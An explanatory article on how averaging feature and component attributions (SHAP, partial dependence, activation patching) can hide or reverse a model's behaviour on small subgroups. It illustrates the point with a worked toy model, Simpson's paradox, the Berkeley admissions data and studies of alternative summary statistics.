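# How averaging attributions over examples can hide or reverse what a model does on subgroups

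## What is being averaged when attributions are summarised?

An attribution is a score for how much an input feature or an internal part of a machine-learning model contributed to one output on one example. The feature might be an applicant's income in a model that scores loan applications, and the internal part might be one layer of a neural network. To describe the whole model, people usually average attributions over many examples and treat the resulting ranking or curve as an account of what the model relies on. This works well if the model treats all examples in much the same way, but if it treats a small group differently, the average can hide what the model does on that group or indicate the opposite.

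Feature attribution grew out of explainable AI, which aims to make the predictions of complex models understandable to their users. Component attribution belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs internally. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that both rest on the same core techniques, such as changing one feature or component and measuring the effect on the output. Researchers in both fields also often average attributions over examples.

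### Scores for a single example

A hypothetical lender scores applicants with a model that uses two yes-or-no features, a steady job and savings. An applicant with neither gets 10 points, one with only a job gets 30, one with only savings gets 20, and one with both gets 60. Maria has both. The job's contribution to her score could be counted as 20 points, which is what a job adds for an applicant with nothing, or as 40, which is what it adds for an applicant who already has savings. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that one feature's effect depends on the value of another.

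The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed. Here there are two orders, so the job gets (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points and savings get (30 + 10) / 2 = 20. These add up to 50, the difference between Maria's 60 and the starting 10.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on this idea. They showed that, among methods that split a prediction into one contribution per feature, only Shapley values meet three requirements at once. One of the three is that the contributions, added to a base value, give the model's output. For feature j out of d features the formula is

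φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every subset of the other features, and v(S) is the model's output when given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Most models cannot run with blanks in their input, so computing v(S) requires values for the features outside S. These usually come from a background sample, a set of reference examples. The method keeps Maria's own values for the features in S, copies the remaining values from each background row in turn, and averages the outputs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use 100 background rows, the size common in SHAP's own tutorials, and stress that a different background distribution defines different Shapley values. In Maria's case, the background so far was one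 applicant with neither a job nor savings. If we replace that applicant with one who has a job but no savings, the attribution for Maria's job falls from 30 to 0 and the attribution for her savings rises from 20 to 30. Both sets of attributions are correct, because they compare Maria with different applicants.

Other attribution methods share this dependence with SHAP. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed the main families of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and found that every one needs a reference point, whether an input of all zeros, the population mean or a blurred copy of the image.

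An individual effect curve shows what the model would predict for one person if one feature changed and everything else about them stayed the same. An analyst draws it by varying the feature across its range and plotting the model's prediction at each value. Maria has a job, so her curve for savings goes from 30 points without them to 60 with them. Tom has no job, and his goes from 10 to 20. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these plots under the name individual conditional expectation, or ICE. In one of its examples, each curve shows how the predicted home price in a Boston census tract changes with the average age of the tract's homes. The rise between two points on such a curve, 30 for Maria and 10 for Tom, is also an attribution, because it measures what savings contribute in that one case.

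Activation patching is a standard tool for studying the inside of a language model. An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one word, or piece of a word, in the prompt. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain the method to non-experts with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the software saves the activations. In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. In their demonstration, one swap at layer 20 changed the answer from Rome to Paris.

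Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the patched output typically falls between the two originals, and they suggest tracking the logits, the raw scores that the model gives each possible next word. Suppose "Paris" trails "Rome" by 6 points before the swap and by 1 point after it. The activation's attribution is then 5 for that pair of prompts. The second prompt plays much the same role as the background sample in SHAP. Patching in activations from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence shows where the model stores the language of the prompt, whereas patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark.

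### From many scores to one number

Write a_j(i) for the attribution of feature or component j on example i, and suppose there are n examples. Two averages do most of the work in practice:

signed mean of j = [ a_j(1) + a_j(2) + … + a_j(n) ] / n

mean absolute attribution of j = [ |a_j(1)| + |a_j(2)| + … + |a_j(n)| ] / n

The signed mean keeps each attribution's sign, so it gives a net direction, while the mean absolute attribution drops the signs and gives a typical size. Both weight every example equally, by 1/n.

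The sign of a feature's Shapley value can differ between people even when the model applies the same rule to all of them. For a model that adds up weighted, independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the person's value for that feature and the average value. A feature with a positive weight therefore gets a negative attribution for everyone who is below average on it. Effect curves avoid this ambiguity because they rise only where raising the feature raises the output.

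The best-known summary is the global feature ranking, which orders features by mean absolute attribution. According to the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot*, passing in the attributions of many examples produces one bar per feature, with the mean absolute value as its length and at most ten bars by default. Passing in a single row plots that example's attributions instead. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, describe this ranking as the status quo in common interpretability tools, and all ten developers in their preliminary interviews used it in their work. In the sciences, the ranking can be used to choose which features stay in a model. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) observe in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that practitioners typically discard features with small averages.

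Each bar in a chart of mean absolute SHAP values is the result of several averages. SHAP first averages over background rows and over orders of adding features to get each person's score. The chart then averages the absolute values of those scores over people. Taking absolute values at this stage cannot recover any opposite effects that offset each other in the earlier averages.

The partial dependence curve, an older summary than SHAP, shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. For a value u of that feature,

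partial dependence at u = [ f(u, rest of example 1) + … + f(u, rest of example n) ] / n

where f is the model. Each term in the sum is one point on one person's individual curve, so the partial dependence curve is the average of the individual curves at every point. If half the lender's applicants are like Maria and half like Tom, the curve for savings goes from 20 points to 40. Its rise of 20 is the signed mean of Maria's 30 and Tom's 10. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, make the same point about the popular global effect plots in general: each aggregates effects on single observations.

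Methods for finding circuits in language models also use a signed mean, taken over prompts instead of people. A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. According to *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), the standard methods score every connection, or edge, on every prompt in a dataset, average each edge's scores over the prompts, and keep the edges that rank highest.

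Averaging is useful because it makes a large set of attributions readable. For one credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues explained the predictions for 9,000 borrowers on ten features, which produced 90,000 attributions. Averaging over borrowers reduces these to ten numbers, one per feature, which fit in a small bar chart. More detailed plots exist, but Okeson and colleagues point out that a model may have hundreds or thousands of features, and that exploring a plot for each is too burdensome.

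The large number of attributions is only one reason to average them. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students examined a language model prompt by prompt. One participant produced more graphs than they could look at. Another found something suggestive on a single prompt but did not know how to turn it into a claim about the model's general behaviour. An average over many prompts helps with both problems because it is short and does not depend on the quirks of one sentence.

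### The worked model

A model small enough to check by hand makes it possible to follow exactly what the averaging does. It has three ordinary inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a fourth input that records whether the example belongs to group A or group B. The four inputs are independent of one another. The output is

s·x1 + 0.4·x2 + t·x3

and the weights s and t depend on the group:

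| Group | Share of examples | Weight on x1 (s) | Weight on x2 | Weight on x3 (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 10% | −0.5 | 0.4 | 2 |

In group A, the model's output depends mostly on x1, somewhat on x2 and not at all on x3. In group B, it depends mostly on x3, which has a stronger effect there than any input has in group A. A higher x1 raises the output in group A but lowers it in group B, half as strongly. The effect of x2 is the same in both groups.

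Suppose two people, one from each group, both have +1 on all three inputs. The output is 1.4 for the person in A and 1.9 for the person in B, and you couldn't tell from these outputs alone that the model treats them differently. Switching x1 to −1 lowers the output by 2 for the person in A but raises it by 1 for the person in B. Switching x3 instead doesn't change the output for the person in A but lowers it by 4 for the person in B.

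The design resembles a simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, in which the slope of one feature is −5 or +5 depending on the value of another. The features in the design are independent, so the results don't depend on how an attribution method fills in an unknown feature. A method can use the feature's overall distribution or its distribution given the known features, and Sarpong and Commey explain that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

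Because group membership is an input, an attribution method could treat it as unknown and fill it in, as it does the other inputs. For the worked model, the simplest rule is to hold each person's group at its true value while the other inputs vary. Within a group the model just adds up weighted inputs whose average is zero, so by Lundberg and Lee's closed form the attributions on any one example are s·x1, 0.4·x2 and t·x3. A member of B with x1 = +1 then gets −0.5 for x1, which matches what the model does in that group. If the group were instead filled in from a background sample of the whole population, the same person would get +0.175 for x1. In half of the orders in which inputs can be revealed, x1 comes before the group, when nine in ten background rows belong to A and a high x1 still raises the expected output. The difference goes into the group input's attribution. The majority's rule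 can therefore affect even a single person's score through the background sample, before anyone averages over people.

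## How can an average hide an effect or reverse its sign?

In the worked model, raising x1 by one unit adds 1 to the output for everyone in group A and subtracts 0.5 for everyone in group B. Group A holds 90% of the examples, so the average effect of x1 is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = +0.85

The average of 0.85 is close to the true value for A but has the wrong sign for B. The calculation is correct, and more examples from the same population would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

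### Group means weighted by group size

Every average over a population has this form. If a share p_g of the examples belongs to group g, and the mean within that group is m_g, then

overall mean = p_1·m_1 + p_2·m_2 + … + p_k·m_k

because adding up the attributions group by group gives the same total as adding them all at once. The equation holds for any way of dividing the population, so a group's own mean may in turn hide smaller groups that differ from one another.

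The table applies the equation to the worked model. One row changes the weight of x1 in group B from −0.5 to −9.

| Input | Effect in A (90%) | Effect in B (10%) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.85 |
| x1, if its weight in B were −9 | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x3 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

The average of 0.85 for x1 is an example of majority dominance. It is close to the larger group's effect because each example counts equally. With two groups, the average differs from each group's effect by the other group's share times the gap between the two effects. For x1 the gap is 1.5, so the average is off by 0.15 for A and by 1.35 for B.

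With a weight of −9 in B, the effects cancel and x1 appears to do nothing, although it changes every output. A group that makes up 10% of the population needs an opposite effect nine times as strong as the majority's to cancel it, and a group of 1% needs one 99 times as strong, so a very small group is unlikely to cancel the majority's effect completely. Two groups of equal size cancel if their effects are equal and opposite.

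The average effect of x3 is low because the model uses x3 only in B. A ranking by average effect puts x3 last, at half the value of x2, although in B its effect is five times that of x2. An analyst who dropped the lowest-ranked input to simplify the model would remove the one that matters most in B. Averaging absolute values would not help, because x3 has no negative effects to offset the positive ones.

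### Why one average cannot contradict every group

A weighted mean always lies between the smallest and largest group means. Replacing every group mean in the equation with the largest one can only raise the total or leave it unchanged. Since the shares add up to 1, the new total equals the largest group mean, which is therefore the upper limit. Replacing every group mean with the smallest one gives the lower limit in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) states that the success rate in a whole population lies between the lowest and highest rates in its parts.

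An average over one fixed population can have the opposite sign from the averages in some of its groups, but not in all of them. If x1 raised the output on average in every group, its overall average would have to be positive. Since the overall average here is +0.85, at least one group must have an average effect of +0.85 or more.

A positive average effect does not guarantee that the effect is positive in most groups. Suppose one group with 60% of the examples has an effect of +1, and four groups with 10% each have an effect of −1. The average is +0.2, although the effect is negative in four of the five groups.

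### Simpson reversals need two averages

The guarantee fails once someone compares two averages. Suppose a model scores applicants to a university, and an auditor compares the mean attribution of the test score for women and for men. In an easy department the mean is 1.1 for women and 1.0 for men. In a hard department, where most test scores count against the applicant, it is −0.9 for women and −1.0 for men. Women are ahead by 0.1 in both departments. But only 20% of the women apply to the easy department, compared with 80% of the men:

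women: 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.50

men: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = +0.60

The totals suggest that the test score helps men and hurts women. This is a Simpson reversal: the comparison goes one way in every department and the other way in the totals. To find out where it comes from, write p_g and q_g for the shares of women and men who apply to department g, and w_g and v_g for their mean attributions there. Then

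women's total − men's total = Σ_g p_g·(w_g − v_g) + Σ_g (p_g − q_g)·v_g

The sum on the left compares women with men inside each department and is +0.1, while the sum on the right compares where they apply and is −1.2. Together they give −1.1, which is −0.50 minus +0.60. If women and men applied to the departments in the same proportions, the right-hand sum would be zero, and the overall difference could not have the opposite sign from the differences within departments.

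The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a theorem that a reversal can occur only if the variable that defines the groups is related to both the outcome and the thing being compared. The ranges of values must also overlap, as they do for men and women in the example, where men in the easy department have a higher value (1.0) than women in the hard one (−0.9). If the lowest value for women were above the highest value for men, no mix of departments could reverse the order.

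The encyclopedia also describes a full reversal of this kind in early Covid-19 data. A larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. Such reversals are probably uncommon in any one table. The encyclopedia cites simulations in which they occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables, though it adds that researchers can divide real data in many ways.

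The name "Simpson's paradox" is often used more broadly than this. *De-paradox Tree* (2026), which presents an algorithm for finding such cases, also uses the name when an effect really differs between subgroups and the total agrees with only some of them. In the worked model, x1 is a case of this second kind, and changing who applies where would not remove it. According to the paper, both causes can be present in the same data.

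### The Berkeley admissions data

The best-known real example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* describes the standard dataset, which covers the six largest departments. Together, these departments admitted 44.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
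|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62.1% | 108 | 82.4% |
| B | 560 | 63.0% | 25 | 68.0% |
| C | 325 | 36.9% | 593 | 33.9% |
| D | 417 | 33.1% | 375 | 34.9% |
| E | 191 | 27.7% | 393 | 23.9% |
| F | 373 | 5.9% | 341 | 7.3% |
| Total | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four departments and men in the other two, C and E, so the reversal is only partial. More than half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

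*Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative of the Shapley value to divide the gap of 14.17 percentage points among the departments. The method gradually changes the men's figures into the women's and attributes the resulting change in the overall rate to each department's numbers of applicants and admissions. Department A accounts for −6.77 points and B for −5.96, although both admitted women at a higher rate than men. In A, the lower number of female applicants contributes +12.15 points, because fewer applicants for the same number of admissions means a higher rate, and the lower number of women admitted contributes −18.92.

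Across all departments, applicant numbers contribute +14.51 points and admission numbers −28.68. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the gap comes from where women and men applied. Their conclusion is right, but these two totals are weak evidence for it because they also reflect the smaller number of women overall. If the 1,835 women had applied to departments in the same proportions as the men and been admitted at the same rates, there would have been no gap, but the method would still have given about +17 points for applicants and −17 for admissions.

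The two sums from the previous example separate the causes more clearly. If men had chosen departments in the same proportions as women, and each department had kept its admission rate for men, 30.2% of the men would have been admitted. The difference in department choice therefore accounts for −14.3 percentage points, slightly more than the whole gap, and differences in admission rates within departments account for +0.1 points, in favour of women.

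The size of the women's advantage depends on how departments are weighted. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page based on a statistics textbook, weights each department by its total number of applicants and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. If departments were weighted by their number of male applicants, the women's rate would be 51.6%, about 7 points above the men's. The advantage grows because these weights count department A far more heavily, where women did best but few applied. Any total that corrects for differences in where men and women apply requires a choice of weights. Whether to compare within departments at all is a causal question, since sex may affect where people apply.

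### Averaging inside a single Shapley value

A group's effect can disappear even from one person's score. This happened to the member of B who got +0.175 for x1 when SHAP filled in the group from the whole population. The general formula follows from the two possible orders of x1 and the group.

If x1 comes first, revealing it changes the expected output by the population's average effect, 0.85·x1. If the group comes first, revealing x1 changes the output by the group's own effect, s·x1. Each happens in half of the orders, so

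attribution of x1 = x1·(0.85 + s) / 2

In B, where s is −0.5, this comes to +0.175·x1, even though increasing x1 for this person would lower the output. Revealing the group after x1 replaces the expected effect of 0.85·x1 with −0.5·x1, a change of −1.35·x1. This happens in half of the orders, so the group input gets −0.675·x1. The two attributions correctly add up to −0.5·x1, but someone who looks only at the score for x1 would get the direction wrong.

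*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains why each input gets half. For independent features, functional ANOVA splits a model into effects of single features and interactions between features. Here x1 has a separate effect of 0.85·x1, and its interaction with the group adds (s − 0.85)·x1. SHAP divides this interaction equally between the two inputs. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) extends the rule to any number of features, with each term shared equally among the features it involves. The same rule produces a small error in group A, whose members get an attribution of 0.1·x3 for x3 even though x3 has no effect on their output.

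Another way to see the problem is to compare the person with one background row at a time. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that an ordinary Shapley value is the average of such comparisons. For a member of B with x1 = +1, the comparisons with rows from A give x1 an average attribution of +0.25, and those with rows from B give −0.5. Weighted by group size, the result is

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = +0.175

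The majority group dominates here too, even though the score is for one person. The sign would be correct only if B made up more than a third of the background sample. A background drawn only from B gives −0.5·x1, which matches what the model does in that group. Group membership then gets an attribution of zero, because the person and every background row belong to the same group.

Researchers have found similar changes in models trained on real data. In a health example from *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), age and sex receive much of the credit when the method compares a 74-year-old man with the general population. When it compares him with other older men, his physical activity counts for much more, because he is more active than most men his age. The paper argues that this comparison is closer to what an epidemiologist would want.

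*Do not explain without context* (2021) explains one credit applicant's score against three backgrounds: all customers, those who repaid and those who defaulted. The first two backgrounds give similar explanations, with monthly income ranked first in both. The paper attributes the similarity to unbalanced data, since most customers repaid and so make up most of a sample of all customers.

None of these backgrounds is right for every purpose. A rejected applicant may want to know how they differ from accepted applicants, and *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to suit such a question. In one of its examples, comparing the applicant with the whole training set makes a feature appear to protect them against rejection. For a member of B, attributions computed with a whole-population background explain why this person's output differs from the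 average person's, but not what would happen if x1 changed.

### Why the signed mean of Shapley values can be zero

The earlier averages of 0.85 and 0.2 were averages of effects per unit. Averaging the signed Shapley values instead gives a different result, which is zero for every feature if the features are independent and the background has the same distribution as the people under study.

SHAP builds mixed examples from a person's known values and a background row. If the features are independent, these mixtures, taken over all people and all rows, have the same distribution as the population. The average of v(S) is therefore the model's average output over the population, for every set S of known features. A Shapley value is built from differences between v(S with j) and v(S), and each difference averages to zero over people, so the Shapley value does too.

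In the worked model, the attribution x1·(0.85 + s)/2 is positive for half of each group and negative by the same amount for the other half, so the signed mean for x1 is zero regardless of how much the model uses it. Subgroups can still have nonzero means, but these must cancel when weighted by subgroup size. If a tenth of the population has a mean Shapley value of +0.9 for some feature, the rest must average −0.1.

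In practice the mean is slightly off zero, because the background and the people under study are separate samples. An analyst may then mistake sampling noise for the direction of an effect. This probably happened in an experiment that Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder to express the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained classifiers on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then averaged the signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, using 100 other sentences as the background.

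To check the scores, they switched off features one at a time in 100 sentences and measured how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. Among the features active in a sentence, the rank correlation between the averaged attributions and the direction of the measured effects was −0.31 for a linear classifier and −0.44 for a small neural network. Attributions computed for each sentence separately had weak positive correlations of +0.14 and +0.09. The researchers conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

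For the linear classifier, their formula suggests why. The signed mean is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's average value in the 2,000 sentences and its average value in the background. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so that difference is mostly noise, and multiplying by it flips the weight's sign more or less at random. Another of their tests supports this explanation. Across 116 features, the classifier's raw weights had a correlation of +0.41 with the direction of the effects, while the averaged SHAP values had a correlation of −0.05.

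The negative correlations are weaker evidence that averaging tends to reverse effects. All 100 sentences share one set of averaged scores from one background sample, so an unrepresentative sample could affect every comparison. Whether the neural network's averaged scores or its scores for individual sentences better predicted the size of effects depended on which features the comparison included. Among features active in a sentence, the averaged scores did better, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.08. With inactive features included, they did worse, at −0.22 against +0.35, partly because switching off an inactive feature changes nothing.

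### VARSHAP's local alternative

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) regard SHAP's dependence on the whole population as a flaw. They demonstrate it with three simulated groups of patients, A, B and C, and a model with two inputs. One version of the model follows the rule X1 + 0.2·X2 for all groups, and the other follows a different rule for group C only. For a patient at the centre of group A, where the two versions are the same, SHAP's attribution for X2 is positive in the first version and negative in the second. The same happens when they replace the trained neural network with the exact formulas, so training errors are not the cause.

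VARSHAP fills in unknown features with values close to the patient's own, using random noise centred on the patient, with a spread proportional to how much each feature varies in the training data. It also uses the Shapley formula to divide up the variance of the output instead of the expected output, so a feature scores highly if fixing its value makes the output vary much less. Some such change is necessary because, in a linear model, an ordinary Shapley value is the weight times the distance from the background average, and that distance is zero if the background is centred on the patient.

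In the simulation, VARSHAP's attributions change little when group C changes. The method also removes the majority's influence in the worked model when each person's group is held at its true value. For a linear model, the size of the score is the squared weight times the variance of the noise. With a noise variance of 1, the scores in B are 0.25 for x1, 0.16 for x2 and 4 for x3. The score for x3 is correctly the largest by far, however small B's share of the population is.

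But squaring the weight discards its sign. A weight of −0.5 gives x1 the same score as a weight of +0.5, so VARSHAP cannot show that x1 has opposite effects in A and B. Gajewski and colleagues intended this, since they require increases and decreases in the output to count equally.

Group membership is a further difficulty because it is a category, and adding a little noise to "group B" has no obvious meaning. A rule that sometimes switched the person to group A would bring A's weights back into the score. The paper's tests on real data don't settle how to handle this. They cover wine quality, Parkinson's disease and images of digits, and the researchers removed a categorical column from the Parkinson's data.

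VARSHAP had a modest overall advantage in those tests. Its best average rank across all measures was 3.39 (lower is better), compared with 3.74 for KernelSHAP, a standard version of SHAP. KernelSHAP came first on three of the six measures of whether the scores reflect what the model does. VARSHAP's largest lead over KernelSHAP was in producing concise explanations. None of the measures tests whether a method detects a subgroup that the model treats differently.

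For group B, an ordinary SHAP explanation gives the right ranking and signs if its background is drawn from B. But an analyst must first learn that B is worth separating to choose that background. VARSHAP can be run on each person without that knowledge.

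## Which summary statistics keep a small group's effect visible?

Averaging absolute values stops positive and negative effects on different people from cancelling. In the worked model, when x1 has a weight of −9 in group B, its average effect is zero, but its mean absolute attribution is 0.9 with a background sample from the whole population. That is more than twice the value for x2, so x1 moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

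The majority group still dominates the scores. With the original weights, x3 still scores only half as much as x2. The scores also don't show the direction of an effect. If the analyst holds each person's group at its true value, x1 scores 0.95 whether its weight in group B is −0.5 or +0.5.

*φ-Table* (2025) points out that a feature can matter a great deal to a model without having a stable positive or negative effect, for instance because its effect differs across regions of the data. The paper's method uses mean absolute attribution only to choose the top few features, then fits a simpler statistical model to the outputs to describe those features' effects. In the worked model, a linear fit would give x1 a coefficient of +0.85, which again matches the majority's direction. If the analyst kept only two inputs, the table would leave out x3.

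Averaging squared attributions makes a small group's effect slightly more visible. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values are the two most common global summaries. Squaring gives large attributions more weight, which favours rare but strong effects. By this measure, x3 still ranks last, but its score of 0.13 is close to x2's 0.16.

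### Range and group averages in the worked model

With a whole-population background, the attributions in group A are ±0.925 for x1, ±0.4 for x2 and ±0.1 for x3. In group B they are ±0.175, ±0.4 and ±1.1. The table summarises them in four ways. The range is the largest attribution minus the smallest. The equal-weight group average is the average of the two groups' mean absolute attributions, so B counts as much as A. The largest group average is the higher of those two means.

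| Summary | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Range | 1.85 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| Equal-weight group average | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Largest group average | 0.925 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

The default measure puts x3 last, and the other three put it first. The range is the easiest of the three to use because it needs no group labels, but a single unusual person can make it large. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, a chart that shows each person's attribution as a dot, the default order gives less emphasis to rare effects of high magnitude. The documentation offers the maximum absolute attribution as an alternative. In the worked model, that maximum equals the largest group average because everyone in a group has attributions of the same size. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the proceedings of a symposium in the Upper Rhine region,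 similarly proposes ranking features by their highest attribution, or by a high quantile if isolated outliers are a problem.

The two group averages require group labels, and the equal-weight average also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. If the analyst split A into nine equal parts that the model treats alike, B would be one group in ten and the equal-weight averages would return to 0.85, 0.40 and 0.20. The largest group average would not change, but it is more sensitive to noise because the highest of many small-group averages will often be high by chance.

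All four summaries measure size, so none can show that x1 has the opposite effect in B. Keeping the signs would not be enough, because a background drawn from the whole population gives x1 the wrong sign even for individual members of B. To see the reversal, the analyst has to summarise B separately and draw the background from B. SHAP can plot a separate bar for each labelled group, such as men and women, but this does not change the background.

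The table omits group membership, which is also an input. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.18, the lowest of the four inputs, while its range is 3.15, by far the highest. This large gap suggests that the model treats a few people very differently depending on their group. An analyst would see this gap only if the model takes the group as an input.

### Percentiles and medians

To protect the range from outliers, an analyst can measure the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles instead. This also removes small groups. Suppose B shrinks from 10% of the population to 4%. The attributions for x3 are then ±0.04 in A and ±1.04 in B. Only 2% of people have +1.04 and 2% have −1.04, so both percentiles fall in group A. The full range of x3 is 2.08, but its 5th-to-95th percentile range is only 0.08, a tenth of the value for x2.

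At its original size, B is on the boundary, with exactly 5% of people at each extreme, so the percentile range of x3 could be as low as 0.2 or as high as 2.2, depending on the sample.

The median is even less sensitive to small groups. The median absolute attribution of x3 in the original model is 0.1, which is the value in A, and it would remain 0.1 however large the attributions in B were if those in A stayed the same. Medians can also produce a full reversal within one population. In this example, two groups of five people have the following absolute attributions for features P and Q:

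| | Feature P | Feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0, 0, 6, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 |
| Group 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 9, 9 |
| Median in group 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Median in group 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Median of all ten people | 1 | 5 |

P has the higher median in both groups but the lower median overall. This reversal cannot happen with means when both features have scores for the same people. The difference between two means is the mean of each person's difference, so the overall difference must lie between the group differences. Here Q has the higher mean in group 1 (6.6 against 3.6), in group 2 (3.9 against 0.6) and overall (5.25 against 2.1). A ranking by mean absolute attribution can therefore misrepresent one group, but it cannot reverse the order of two features if that order is the same in every group.

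### What developers did with four rankings

Okeson and colleagues did the main study of alternatives to the default ranking. Some of the ten developers in their first round of interviews already knew that this ranking gives too little weight to features that are rare but influential when present. The researchers then compared four statistics on two models: the mean absolute attribution, the range, the 5th-to-95th percentile range, and the share of people for whom a feature has one of the three largest absolute attributions.

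One model used 1994 US census records (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. The default ranking by mean absolute attribution therefore does not always favour the majority, since large attributions in a small group can raise the average and make a feature look more widely important than it is.

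The other model used data from NHANES, a long-running US health survey, to predict the risk of death. Attributions for red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count ranked highly once the researchers cut off the extremes. They suggest that the white count matters for a larger group of people, while outliers may explain the red count's large range. That is plausible, but a small group with its own mechanism could also explain it, since the 4% version of group B produces the same pattern for x3.

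Seven of the ten developers returned for a second interview. Each studied a model first with the default ranking and then with all four. They had to describe what the model had learned, explain it to a non-expert and decide how they would start debugging it. Three looked for features that ranked highly on several lists, which made them more confident that these features were important. Five looked for features whose position changed and tried to find out why. One traced the high position of capital gain to outliers. Another found patients in the health data with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausibly low reading that was probably a missing or wrong value.

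The developers became less sure of their first answers when they were given four rankings. One said, "Now I'm a little hesitant, because I'm not sure." The researchers had hoped for this, since they considered the default ranking overly simple. Both versions included plots of every person's attributions, so much of the information was there from the start, but it wasn't prominent enough to make people cautious. The most common complaint was about time. One developer said that people under pressure in industry might not look at the extra charts.

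The interviews show that disagreement between rankings can prompt people to investigate, but not that people end up with a more accurate picture, because the researchers did not score the answers against what the models do. Everyone also saw the default ranking first, so some of the added doubt may have come from spending longer with the model. The problems the developers found were outliers and suspicious data, not groups to which the model applied a different rule.

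Okeson and colleagues call the choice of the top three arbitrary, and in the worked model the order of x2 and x3 depends on the cutoff. Among the three ordinary inputs, x1 ranks first for everyone in A and x3 for everyone in B. Counting only first places puts x3 (10%) ahead of x2 (0%), but counting places in the top two puts x2 (100%) far ahead of x3 (still 10%).

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) studies reward models, which learn to score chatbot answers according to human preferences. For each feature, it reports the mean absolute SHAP value, the correlation between the SHAP values and the feature's own values, a linear measure of sensitivity, and a harmonic mean rank. To calculate the harmonic mean rank, the analyst ranks the features separately for each example, then averages each feature's ranks in a way that gives more weight to the examples where it ranks near the top. In the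 worked model, x2 gets a rank of 2 and x3 a rank of 2.5, so x3 is still last. It would overtake x2 only if B made up more than a quarter of the population.

The correlation is more revealing, at 1 for x2, 0.97 for x1 and 0.55 for x3. When an input has only two possible values, a positive correlation below 1 means that its effect varies between people. The low correlation for x3 is therefore a reason to look for a subgroup, but the one for x1 is so close to 1 that it gives little hint of a problem.

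### Tests on text and hospital data

Later research on aggregation has mostly examined whether highly ranked features change a model's predictions. Text is a hard case because most words are absent from most documents. Xie and Al-Moubayed observe a similar pattern inside GPT-2, where the features with the highest average attributions are often inactive in a given sentence.

*NormLime* (2019) averages a feature's attributions only over the examples that use it. In the worked model, this helps if each person's background comes from their own group. Attributions for x3 are then exactly zero in A and ±2 in B, so leaving out the zeros raises its score from 0.2 to 2. It doesn't help with a whole-population background, because everyone in A gets ±0.1 for x3. There are then no zeros to leave out, and the score stays at 0.2.

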